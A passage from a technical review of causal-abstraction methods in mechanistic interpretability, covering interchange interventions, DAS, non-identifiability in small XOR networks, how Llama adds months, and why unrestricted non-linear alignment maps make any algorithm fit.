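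The first test was a logic task for GPT-2 small. The network sees six symbols, t₀ to t₅, and has to evaluate a formula with three conditions:

- o₁ is true if t₂ and t₄ are different.
- o₂ is true if t₀ and t₅ are different.
- o₃ is true if t₁ and t₃ are the same.

The right answer is (o₁ ∧ o₂) ∨ o₃, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The formula (o₁ ∨ o₃) ∧ (o₂ ∨ o₃) gives the same answer on every input. GPT-2 trained only on inputs and answers, so it could have learned either formula. It got 99.7 percent of the test examples right.

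The researchers deliberately started with a causal model that was too simple, whose only variable was the final answer. As expected, DAS found the answer at the last token. It also found a direction at an earlier token, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 78 percent.

The well-explained group consisted of inputs for which o₁ ∧ o₂ is false. The answer on those inputs is o₃, so a site that holds only o₃ will look as if it holds the whole answer until a swap involves an input for which o₁ ∧ o₂ is true.

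This accounts for nearly all of the missing 22 percent. Suppose the site holds o₃ exactly, and the three conditions are independent and each true half the time. If o₃ is true in the source, the swap makes the network answer "true", which is also the source's answer, so the swap succeeds. If o₃ is false in the source, the swap succeeds only when o₁ ∧ o₂ has the same value in both inputs, which happens in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 percent of cases. The expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81 percent, which leaves only about 3 percentage points that could be due to noise.

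The other group, in which o₁ ∧ o₂ is true, also had a high IIA, but this is much weaker evidence. Every answer in that group is "true", so no swap should change the output, and even a site with no effect on the output would have a high IIA.

The researchers next gave o₁ ∧ o₂ its own variable. DAS found it almost perfectly at a later token in layer 7, and more weakly at another token in layer 5. Grouping the inputs by the swaps at the weaker site produced a group in which o₁ is always false. The algorithm again predicts no changes within this group, because o₁ ∧ o₂ can't be true there, so the grouping alone is little more than a hint. A separate DAS search located o₁ at the weaker site and o₃ at the site where the investigation had begun. From the two rounds together, the researchers worked out the full order of computation, in which o₁ and o₂ combine first and o₃ joins at the end.

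*Bucketing the Good Apples* concludes that GPT-2 uses (o₁ ∧ o₂) ∨ o₃ and not the equivalent formula. One pair of inputs shows how a swap can distinguish the two formulas. The base is (0, 1, 0) and the source is (1, 0, 0), where the values are in the order o₁, o₂, o₃, and 1 means true and 0 means false. The correct answer for both inputs is 0.

- If the site holds o₁ ∧ o₂, its value on the source is 1 ∧ 0 = 0. The network combines this with the base's o₃ and outputs 0 ∨ 0 = 0.
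- If the site holds o₁ ∨ o₃, its value on the source is 1 ∨ 0 = 1. The network combines this with the base's o₂ ∨ o₃, which is 1, and outputs 1 ∧ 1 = 1.

The predictions for o₁ ∧ o₂ and o₁ ∨ o₃ differ on 20 of the 64 ordered pairs of truth values, so a site that held o₁ ∨ o₃ would match the predictions for o₁ ∧ o₂ only 69 percent of the time. The nearly perfect score at the later token is therefore good evidence that this site doesn't hold o₁ ∨ o₃. But a network can compute different values in different places, so searching for o₁ ∨ o₃ would have tested the rival more directly, and the study reports no such search.

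The paper describes this as recovering the hypothesis from scratch, which is somewhat overstated, because the researchers had the truth values of o₁, o₂ and o₃ for every input and could easily see what the members of a group had in common. On a task whose steps nobody knows, researchers would have to guess what the members share. The paper acknowledges that the method needs a defined task and a candidate algorithm to start from, and that its experiments mostly involve one variable at a time. With several interacting variables, small errors add up and large groups become harder to find.

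### First and last in a list

The second test is also about how language models look up facts from a list in the prompt. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and is then asked who filled a particular container. It answers more than 98 percent of these questions correctly. If the positional model is right and the source question is about the second statement, a swap should make Gemma name the second person in the base list.

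The researchers swapped the whole hidden state at the last token in layer 15 between all pairs of 512 prompts. The graph had a density of only 24 percent. Most questions in the well-explained group were about the first three statements or the last one, while most in the poorly explained group were about the fourth to the ninth.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found the same weakness at the middle positions by measuring how well swaps worked at each position. The grouping method revealed it without anyone first sorting the results by position.

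To test whether the pattern held for new prompts, the researchers trained a classifier whose only input was the position asked about. It learned to admit a prompt if the question was about statement 1, 2, 3 or 10. Among the admitted prompts, the IIA was 90 percent and the density 81 percent. These figures are consistent, since two swaps that each succeed 90 percent of the time will both succeed about 81 percent of the time. If the questions are spread evenly over the list, the four positions supply 16 percent of all pairs and roughly 13 points of the overall density, so only about one in eight of the other pairs can be joined.

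An intervention at a site with no effect would succeed only when both questions were about the same position. That is true of about a quarter of the pairs in the well-explained group, too few to produce this result. The positional model therefore seems to capture something specific about how the network works, even though it is wrong for most of the list.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied nine language models on ten tasks of this kind and found that the models combine mechanisms in the middle of the list, rather than switching to another algorithm there. As the list grows, the positional signal becomes noisy in the middle, and the models supplement it with two other mechanisms. The lexical mechanism finds the answer through the word paired with it, and the reflexive mechanism points directly at the answer. All three can contribute to the same answer.

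Dividing the inputs into groups can't describe this properly, because it assigns each input to one algorithm. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead built a causal model that mixes the three mechanisms and predicts a probability for every possible next token. Its predictions had 95 percent agreement with the language models' probabilities. This comparison is also more detailed than IIA, which compares only the top answers.

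A network that runs several mechanisms on all its inputs can therefore look as if it implements the algorithm on only some of them. For example, the positional mechanism may still be active in the middle of the list, but too weak there to determine the answer.

### Choosing the inputs after seeing the results

With any of these methods, a researcher can get a high score by discarding the failures. If swaps among 100 inputs fail at random 22 percent of the time, a thorough search would still find a group of about 12 inputs in which every swap succeeds. That group's IIA of 100 percent would not be evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Such groups are easier to find when the requirements are looser or there are more candidate algorithms.

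*Bucketing the Good Apples* addresses this with its classifiers. If a group arose by luck, its members would have nothing in common that a classifier could use to recognise new ones. The researchers trained one kind of classifier on features they labelled by hand, such as the position the prompt asks about. The other kind used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the logic task, both kinds could predict which group new inputs belonged to, and they largely agreed. In the list task, the prompts that the autoencoder-based classifier put in the group had an IIA of 98 percent and a density of 97 percent, better than those chosen by the position-based classifier.

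This is a good answer to the objection that the result was luck, particularly in the list task, where the researchers also scored swaps among the newly admitted prompts. The comparison between the two classifiers needs some caution, because a classifier can raise the IIA just by admitting fewer inputs. The share of inputs admitted should be reported with the IIA, as strength should in the method of Pîslar and colleagues.

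A group can still pass for trivial reasons even when its membership is predictable, and the study's third test may be an example. Llama-3.1-8B completes sentences such as "People in Paris speak". Swapping a subspace at the city's last token in layer 14 should change the answer from French to the language of the source city. The researchers learned this subspace with multi-task DAS to leave the city's other attributes, such as its continent and time zone, unchanged. The IIA on held-out examples was only 14.3 percent, and the graph had a density of about 10 percent.

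The search found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98 percent. The remaining cities had a very low IIA. A classifier reproduced this division with 90 percent accuracy. The researchers conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general, because multi-task DAS protected the other attributes but captured the target attribute less fully.

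A simpler explanation that also fits these figures is that the subspace has no effect. When both cities are English-speaking, the algorithm predicts that Llama will still answer "English", so a subspace with no effect would succeed on every such pair. It would fail whenever the languages differ, and the search would find the largest language first, then the next largest. The subspace would also leave the other attributes unchanged. The classifier provides no evidence against this explanation, because it only has to recognise which cities are English-speaking or Spanish-speaking.

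A stricter check would set the membership rule first, then draw new inputs and count only the swaps that should change the answer. For the language subspace, those are swaps between an English-speaking and a Spanish-speaking city, and the study found that they fail.

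## When several algorithms pass the test

Even if one algorithm scores 100 percent on every input, a different algorithm may too. How much this matters depends on whether both explanations can be true.

### Which explanations conflict

Two explanations can describe one computation at different levels of detail. Network B, which adds x and y, then adds z, passes the test for a causal model whose only intermediate variable is P = x + y, and also for a model with a second intermediate variable, w, that copies z. Dropping w from the second model gives the first, so researchers don't have to choose between them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues more generally that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and that no level of description is uniquely the mechanism.

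One algorithm can also pass at several sites. This may be harmless too, because a network can copy a value to later layers or other token positions. But two explanations can't both be right if the output depends on the value at the first site in one and only on the value at the second site in the other.

The clearest conflict is between algorithms that compute different intermediate sums. Network C, which holds x, y and z in separate neurons, scores 100 percent for x + y when researchers swap its first two neurons, for y + z when they swap the last two, and for x + z when they swap the first and third. Each of these three algorithms adds a different two numbers first. All three pass on every pair of inputs, although the network itself doesn't add any two of the numbers first.

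Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Non-identifiability means that a test accepts several incompatible explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes it from estimation error, where a score varies with the random seed or the sample, and from misspecification, where even the best explanation fits poorly. A larger sample reduces estimation error, but it can't separate the three algorithms for Network C, which are tied on all million pairs.

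### An exhaustive search in small networks

To find out how common such ties are, Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. Each network learned a logical function of two inputs, A and B, which were each 0 or 1. One function was XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The networks had two hidden layers of equal width.

The search for algorithms had three steps:

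1. List every formula up to a certain length that computes the function with "and", "or" and "not". For XOR, there were 56.
2. Treat the formula's intermediate steps as variables, and try every way of mapping them onto groups of neurons.
3. Run the interchange interventions for each variable, and keep the mappings that score 100 percent for all of them.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction. They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute the function when the rest is removed, and then for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate.

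Only two algorithms were tested by hand on one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Both passed, with 159 different mappings between them. A search in the opposite direction, which started from circuits and then labelled them, found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They had an average of 536 valid labellings each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of the network.

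For another XOR network, the paper lists every formula that passed, which makes it possible to see what the ties consist of. Four of the 56 formulas passed, with 12 mappings in total. In words, they are:

- "not both" and "at least one"
- not ("both" or "neither")
- not ("both" or "neither"), and "at least one"
- not (("both" or "neither") or "neither")

The first two formulas are effectively the same algorithm with the labels for true and false exchanged, because "both" is the opposite of "not both" and "neither" is the opposite of "at least one". They make the same prediction for every swap, and the paper maps them onto the same neurons. The third and fourth formulas are related in the same way, so there are effectively two algorithms rather than four, and six mappings rather than 12.

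The two remaining formulas do disagree, because the long one checks twice whether either input is 1. A swap should be able to distinguish them. If the third neuron of the first hidden layer holds "at least one", then swapping it with (0, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source makes the short formula predict 1. The long formula still predicts 0, because it stores the result of its first check in another neuron, which the swap doesn't change. The paper lists both formulas as perfect with "at least one" at this neuron, although under its own definition of IIA only one of them can be. Its counts are therefore better evidence that ties are common than of the exact number of ties.

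In the basic version of the experiment, an average of 2.7 algorithms passed the test per network, with 2.8 mappings each. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one.

Fewer explanations passed when the training task was made harder by having the network learn several logical functions at once. The number fell with each additional function up to four, with no clear change after that. A likely reason for the drop is that a network that learns more functions has fewer spare neurons in which to find an accidental match.

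Training the networks to a very low error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that passed the test, and adding noise to the inputs did not significantly affect the search for algorithms. Several explanations also passed in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logical function.

### How far the results carry over

XOR has four inputs, so there are only 16 ordered pairs of a base and a source. Four pair an input with itself, so swapping changes nothing. That leaves 12 informative swaps for each variable, each with two possible outputs. If the result of each swap were a coin toss, a wrong explanation would match all 12 about once in 4,096 attempts, and an exhaustive search makes a great many attempts. Adding three digits has almost a million informative pairs and 28 possible outputs, so lucky matches should be far rarer. But Network C shows that luck isn't the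 only cause of ties.

Larger networks also offer more places to look for a match. DAS can use any direction in a hidden state with thousands of dimensions, whereas Méloux and colleagues considered only groups of whole neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows that practically any algorithm can fit if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Nobody has established whether the number of informative tests or the number of possible matches grows faster as networks get larger.

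Méloux and colleagues also tried one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones and had two layers of 128 neurons. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits. This is weak evidence that ties persist at scale, because those layers are about as small as the XOR network and the search counted circuits, not algorithms that passed an interchange test. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also studies circuits, and varies seven choices that analysts could reasonably make in more than one way. It concludes that the evidence for a circuit does not hold up when these choices change, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to toy networks.

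### Ways to choose between explanations

One response is to stop looking for a single correct algorithm. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects this to constructive empiricism, the view that a theory should predict what we can observe and need not describe hidden mechanisms accurately. Physicists already accept two formulations of classical mechanics, an example given by Méloux and colleagues. The two formulations posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

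The comparison with physics works only if the rival explanations agree about everything that researchers might want to predict. Explanations of a network usually agree only on the interventions that researchers have tried. If researchers want to change x + y in Network C, any explanation that lets them do this reliably is good enough. But if they want to predict what happens when the neuron that holds y fails, the algorithm that adds x and y first doesn't help, because it doesn't mention that neuron. An algorithm with separate variables for x, y and z gives the right answer. It is reasonable to accept several explanations for a stated purpose, but researchers need to test them again for each new purpose.

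We could also choose the simplest algorithm, but this doesn't help us choose between x + y, y + z and x + z in Network C, because renaming the digits turns each of these algorithms into the others. Comparing the complexity of the maps is more useful here. The map for x only has to copy one neuron, while the map for x + y has to add two digits. Preferring maps that compute less therefore favours the correct account, in which the network holds the digits separately and adds them in one step.

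Researchers have no agreed general way to measure simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls this an open question and proposes comparing how accurate explanations are at a given level of simplicity. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor circuit size could single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more component. Training may not produce the algorithm that a person would find simplest.

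A stricter test aligns all the variables at once, as in the formal definition that *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) restates. Researchers can then swap several variables together, whereas Méloux and colleagues scored one variable at a time.

This would make a difference in the XOR network with the published list. The short formula is listed as passing with "not both" in the second neuron of the first hidden layer and "at least one" in either the first neuron or the third. Suppose both mappings do pass every single swap:

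- Use the mapping with "at least one" in the first neuron. Take (0, 1) as the base and copy only the first neuron from (0, 0). The formula predicts 0, and because this mapping passes, the network outputs 0.
- Now use the mapping with "at least one" in the third neuron. Take (0, 0) as the base and copy the second and third neurons together from (0, 1). The formula predicts 1, because both of its variables now come from (0, 1).

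Both interventions produce the same hidden layer, with the first neuron's value from (0, 0) and the other two from (0, 1). The network must therefore output 0 in the second case too, so the second mapping fails. The same argument with the first and third neurons exchanged rules out the first mapping. Both mappings fail when researchers swap the variables together, even though they look perfect when the variables are swapped one at a time.

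More than one algorithm can still pass the stricter test. In Network C, researchers can assign P = x + y to the first two neurons and w = z to the third, or P = y + z to the last two and w = x to the first. Both alignments predict every joint swap correctly. Requiring the variables to appear in the right causal order doesn't rule out either one, because in both alignments P comes directly after the input digits and directly before the answer.

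Researchers can also add input pairs for which the rival algorithms predict different outputs, if such pairs exist. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes the general problem as underdetermination, in which several incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence and researchers can choose between them only by making further assumptions. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* assumes that a system's causal graph has a low-rank structure and proves identifiability results for such systems. An assumption like this has to be true of the network, and the test can't show that it is.

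The last option is to look for other kinds of evidence. Méloux and colleagues recommend a framework from cognitive neuroscience, in which an explanation becomes more credible as it meets several independent criteria. A recent study of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B shows how other evidence can distinguish between algorithms when interchange interventions on the original task could not.

### How Llama adds months

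When someone asks which month comes six months after August, Llama could find the answer in two ways. It could use modular addition, moving six places around a circle of 12 months from August to February. It could also use ordinary addition, adding 6 to August's number, 8, to get 14 and then converting 14 to February.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* concludes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition, although modular addition seemed the more natural guess. Earlier work had found that language models arrange months and weekdays in circles inside their hidden states, and that small networks trained on modular addition use periodic representations.

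The researchers compared questions about months, weekdays and hours with plain sums such as "6 + 8 =". They used DAS at the last token to find the starting point (such as August), the offset (six) and the answer (February). The training and test pairs contained only questions that Llama answers correctly. The table shows the IIA on new pairs in layer 18. They measured the starting point and the offset just before the layer's MLP, the part of the layer that transforms each token's hidden state separately, and the answer just after it.

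| Task | Starting point | Offset | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points just after the MLP, so Llama seems to combine the two inputs there. But the scores don't show how it combines them, because both algorithms contain a starting point, an offset and an answer.

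Further swaps between month questions would not show whether Llama stores the sum or only the position on the circle. The two algorithms are incompatible, but they predict the same answer for every swap within the task. For example, three months after June gives a sum of 9 and nine months after December gives a sum of 21, but both answers are September. Under either algorithm, a swap from either question makes Llama answer "September".

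To tell the algorithms apart, the researchers copied the internal state from a month question into a plain addition problem, where 9 and 21 lead to different outputs. They made the copy in a subspace that combined the DAS subspaces for the two tasks' answers. If Llama had already reduced the sum to a position on the circle, questions with the same answer should produce the same output. Instead, Llama gave different numbers for sums such as 9 and 21. It output the predicted sum in more than 60 percent of cases and never output a month.

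This figure includes some answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that Llama doesn't need to represent the hundreds digit when it works with months, so the copied state doesn't specify it.

Copying the state also showed that Llama can compute the right sum and still give the wrong month. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying its state from that question into an addition problem can produce 30, the right sum. Among month questions that Llama answered incorrectly, 63 percent of interventions produced the right sum, so many of its mistakes come from converting the sum to a month.

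A swap in the other direction tests whether Llama's later layers can use such a sum. When the researchers copied the state from "6 + 8 =" into a month question, the predicted answer was "February". These swaps succeeded at least 40 percent of the time in all three cyclic tasks. On the month task, the success rate was about as high as Llama's ordinary accuracy.

One objection, based on Network C, is that the copied subspace might hold the month number and the offset separately, leaving later layers to add them. This is unlikely, because the researchers copied the state from after the point where the IIA for the starting month falls sharply and that variable is no longer separately available.

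Other evidence agrees with the swaps. Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 percent of those with a larger sum. If Llama added by moving around a circle, counting four months on from November should be no harder than from January. Probes also found the circle of months at the token for the starting month. At the last token, they did not find it in layer 18, but only in layers 22 to 25, after Llama had combined the inputs.

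The researchers then looked at how Llama represents the sum. They trained probes on plain addition to find features that repeat at regular intervals as the sum increases. The clearest intervals were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than a cycle of 7, 12 or 24. Changing these features also changed Llama's answers about months, weekdays and hours. For example, the sum for "four months after March" is 7, and steering it to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The effect was clear on average but unreliable for individual questions, and the researchers had to make the features ten times as strong as normal to produce it.

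Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the total. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 95 to 24 percent on plain addition and from 81 to 37 percent on months, for offsets of up to a year. Setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero left accuracy at 86 percent on addition and 78 percent on months.

The case is strong for months and hours but weaker for weekdays. Copying a state from a weekday question into an addition problem gave numbers that were four too high, as if Monday were day 5. The researchers adopted this numbering after seeing the results and say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. They also studied only one model and did not work out how it converts 14 to February.

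Choosing the simplest algorithm would probably have led to the wrong conclusion here. Modular addition computes the answer directly from the inputs, while Llama first computes a number and then converts it back to a month. The extra step makes more sense given that Llama reuses the same addition mechanism for several tasks.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers sometimes need to know only whether two networks solve a task in the same way. If a small network and a large one use the same algorithm, for instance, researchers can study the small one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first stating what it is.

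They call two algorithms equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this definition, two algorithms can both pass on the same network, as in the ties Méloux and colleagues found, without being equivalent. For example, Network C passes for both "add x and y first" and "add y and z first", but Network B passes only for "add x and y first", so the two algorithms are not equivalent.

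Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva approximate the comparison:

1. Make variants of both networks by changing components that don't affect the task. A variant should still use the same algorithm as the original.
2. Measure how well a linear map can convert the hidden states of one network into those of another. The better the conversion, the closer the two networks are.
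3. For each of the two networks, count how often one variant is at least as close to another variant of the same network as it is to a variant of the other network.

The two shares from the last step, f₁ and f₂, give a score called congruity:

congruity = 1 − |f₁ + f₂ − 1|

If the networks use the same algorithm, a network's own variants should be closer only about half the time, so both shares should be about 0.5 and congruity about 1. If a network's own variants are always closer, both shares are 1 and congruity is 0.

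The formula can be misleading, because congruity is also 1 if one share is 1 and the other is 0. This could happen if the first network's variants were nearly identical while the second network's were widely scattered around them. Reporting the two shares separately would show when this happens.

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that use counting to detect duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and was 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how similar different algorithms were.

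They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on sentences like the one where John gives something to Mary. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and the Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. Models from one family also have similar designs and training data, which could make their hidden states alike even if their algorithms differed. The test on known algorithms is therefore better evidence for the method.

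With this method, researchers still have to find out which components matter before they can make the variants. If two networks get a high score, they also have to work out which algorithm the networks share.

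## When a flexible map makes every algorithm fit

DAS rotates a hidden state before swapping part of it, and a rotation is a linear function. The general theory of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear functions, as long as they are invertible and give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinates. Such a function is called an alignment map, and the rotation in DAS is one example. As in DAS, researchers swap some of the new coordinates, then apply the inverse map to get a hidden state for the later layers.

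In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that if the test allows any invertible map, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. Three algorithms tied in Network C, but with unrestricted maps nearly every algorithm for the task would tie, so passing the test would show only that the network gets the answers right.

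### What the theorem assumes

The theorem needs five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, which means that one could list them one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and of digital images.
- No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs never produce the same hidden state.
- Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some hidden state at that layer makes the network give that answer by a clear margin.
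- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them. One neuron per variable is enough, as long as each layer has at least one neuron to spare.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights meet the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic, even though this assumption looks the most demanding. The third can fail in language models, because the last layer may be too narrow to make every token in the vocabulary the top choice. In practice, nearly every token still seems able to be the top choice.

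The theorem covers every interchange intervention, including swaps that take a value from a run in which other variables have already been swapped.

### How the proof works

Suppose a network receives two bits, a and b, and has to output b. Its first hidden neuron holds a, its second holds b, and it outputs 1 if the second neuron is above 0.5. A roundabout algorithm for the same task first computes P = a XOR b, then outputs O = P XOR a. It always gives the right answer because the second XOR undoes the first.

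The network plainly doesn't work this way, and a swap can show it. Take (1, 1) as the base and (0, 1) as the source. P is 1 on the source, so the algorithm predicts 1 XOR 1 = 0, although the right answer to both inputs is 1. Swapping whole neurons can't produce a 0 here, and no DAS rotation predicts all 16 pairs of inputs correctly. An unrestricted map can be built to do so in four steps:

1. Give each of the four hidden states a code number: 1 for (0, 0), 2 for (0, 1), 3 for (1, 0) and 4 for (1, 1).
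2. Let the map replace each hidden state with its code written twice, so that (1, 1) becomes (4, 4). The first coordinate belongs to P and the second is the spare. Since the code identifies the input, the first coordinate determines P.
3. Swap the first coordinate. The base is (4, 4) and the source is (2, 2), so the result is (2, 4). No input produces this combination, so we are still free to decide which hidden state it stands for.
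4. Decide. The combination (2, 4) reveals both the base and the source, so we can work out that the algorithm predicts 0. We then let the inverse map send (2, 4) to some unused hidden state that makes the network output 0, such as (4, −12).

The table shows this step for four of the 12 combinations that no input produces.

| Base (a, b) | Source (a, b) | Algorithm's prediction | Hidden state we choose | Network's output |
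|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | (4, −12) | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 13) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, −11) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | (3, 14) | 1 |

Each combination gets its own hidden state, so the map stays invertible, and the IIA is 100 percent even though the network never computes an XOR. We computed the XOR ourselves when we chose where to send each combination.

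The full proof does the same for infinitely many inputs. There are more real numbers than entries in any countable list, so the codes never run out. The hidden states don't run out either. A network's output changes continuously, so if one hidden state gives an answer by a clear margin, all states close enough to it give the same answer.

When the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof builds one map per layer. No layer loses information, so the next layer's hidden state still encodes which inputs the earlier swaps used, and the next map can depend on them.

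The same method makes Network A pass the interchange test for x + y, so the test no longer distinguishes A from B when the maps are unrestricted.

### Maps that gradient descent can find

The map in the proof is a giant lookup table, and nobody would build one for a real network. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested what happens when researchers train maps of increasing flexibility. They used three kinds:

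- The identity map leaves the hidden state as it is. A greedy search picks neurons for each variable one at a time, choosing the neuron that helps most.
- The orthogonal map is the one that DAS uses.
- The non-linear map is a reversible network, or RevNet. Each of its layers splits the vector in two, adds a learned function of the second half to the first half, and then adds a learned function of the new first half to the second. Subtracting in the opposite order undoes this, however complicated the learned functions are. Adding layers or widening them makes the map more flexible.

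Their first task was hierarchical equality, with a trained network of three layers that was right more than 99 percent of the time. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and scored it on 10,000 new ones. (The objects are lists of real numbers, so the inputs aren't countable and the theorem doesn't strictly apply.)

The identity map generally did worst. With the orthogonal map, the IIA for the two algorithms that store verdicts fell sharply in the third layer, much as in the original DAS study. With a ten-layer RevNet, their IIA was close to 100 percent in every layer.

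The third layer may store the verdicts in some curved form that DAS couldn't find. But it also still contains nearly all the information about the input, so the RevNet could be computing the verdicts itself, and the score would be the same in both cases.

The researchers also applied the most flexible maps to the first layer of an untrained network with random weights, and reached more than 80 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 percent. The maps can't have found an algorithm that this network had learned, which makes the second reading hard to dismiss.

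### Naming the recipient

In the second task, real language models had to complete sentences like the one where John gives an apple to Mary. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other person's name.

Sutter and colleagues swapped hidden states in the middle layer of four Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with an eight-layer RevNet as the map, the algorithm fitted untrained versions of all four models almost perfectly. It fitted the fully trained 31M and 70M models less well than their untrained versions. The researchers suggest that the hidden states of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder to extract with the map.

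These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Under the formal definition, an untrained Pythia model fails before any swap, because it gives wrong answers on ordinary inputs. A test that consists of swaps between different inputs barely detects this failure. After such a swap, the later layers receive the inverse map's output, which can be a state that produces the predicted name whether or not the model would have produced that name on its own.

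The near-100 percent IIA also suggests that the swapped coordinates held more than the variable. If they held only whether the giver was named first or second, a swap would change nothing when the base and the source agreed on this, and the model would give its usual answer. With equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, this would happen in half of all swaps. An untrained model that picks the right name half the time would then be wrong in a quarter of all swaps, so IIA couldn't exceed 75 percent. To exceed that limit, the map must carry something else over from the source, as the code numbers do in the proof.

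### An algorithm that didn't fit

On hierarchical equality, one algorithm fit poorly under every map. It stores only the identity of the first object, and it stayed at about 50 percent even with the RevNet. A perfect map exists if the theorem's assumptions hold at least approximately, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason the maps failed.

They first checked whether the network had discarded the information. They ran 1.28 million random inputs through it, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same hidden state, so the hidden states identify the first object.

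They then scored the map on the swaps it had been trained on, where memorising the results would be enough to score well. With all 1.28 million training swaps, the RevNet still didn't get above 55 percent. When they trained it on only 1,000 swaps, it could memorise the arbitrary results and scored over 99 percent on those swaps. They concluded that the RevNet was too small for the complicated function the proof requires.

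The geometry of the hidden states may explain why this algorithm is so much harder to fit. In the third layer, the closest pairs of inputs with the same two verdicts were about 45 times closer together than the closest pairs with different verdicts. Among the raw inputs, they were only about twice as close. Training has moved the inputs that the network can treat alike closer together, and a map that must recover exactly which object came first has to separate them again.

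The failure is mildly reassuring, because it means a trainable map of limited size doesn't make every algorithm fit. But the limit came from the RevNet's size, which nobody had chosen in order to rule out algorithms, and a larger RevNet might well have succeeded.

### Are linear maps enough?

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, because they can't act as a lookup table. They can still give false positives, though, and they miss any variable that the network stores non-linearly. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map can fail even when the network has the variable, while a flexible map can succeed by computing the variable itself.

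The seriousness of the dilemma's first horn depends on how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists studies that used linear methods to locate variables in tasks as varied as arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax. A plausible reason these methods work is that a layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a variable that lies along a direction is easy for the next layer to use. Neuroscientists rely on a similar argument when they fit linear models to brain recordings. But the listed studies all assumed linearity from the start, so they could only find linear examples.

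Several apparent counterexamples turn out to be compatible with linear maps. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, but DAS can swap either if it has enough directions. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have argued that the linear hypothesis has always allowed features with several dimensions. An early study of a GPT model trained on the board game Othello found that the model represented the board non-linearly, but later work found a linear representation by describing each piece as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

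The clearest real counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to repeat the sequence they had read. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, so symbols in different positions were layered like an onion.

A made-up example with two symbols shows why DAS can't handle this. Let A be the direction (1, 0) and B the direction (0, 1). The first symbol in a sequence has size 1 and the second has size 10.

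- The base "AB" gives the hidden state (1, 10).
- The source "BA" gives (10, 1).
- If we take only the first symbol from the source, we should get "BB", which is (0, 11).

The swap therefore has to change the base by (−1, +1), but the source minus the base is (9, −9), which points the opposite way. A DAS swap adds the projection of this difference onto the chosen subspace. A projection can't point opposite to the original vector, so no subspace works. The swap can succeed with a non-linear map that separates the units digit from the tens digit in each number. It then takes the units digits (0, 1) from the source, keeps the base's tens digits, and produces (0, 11).

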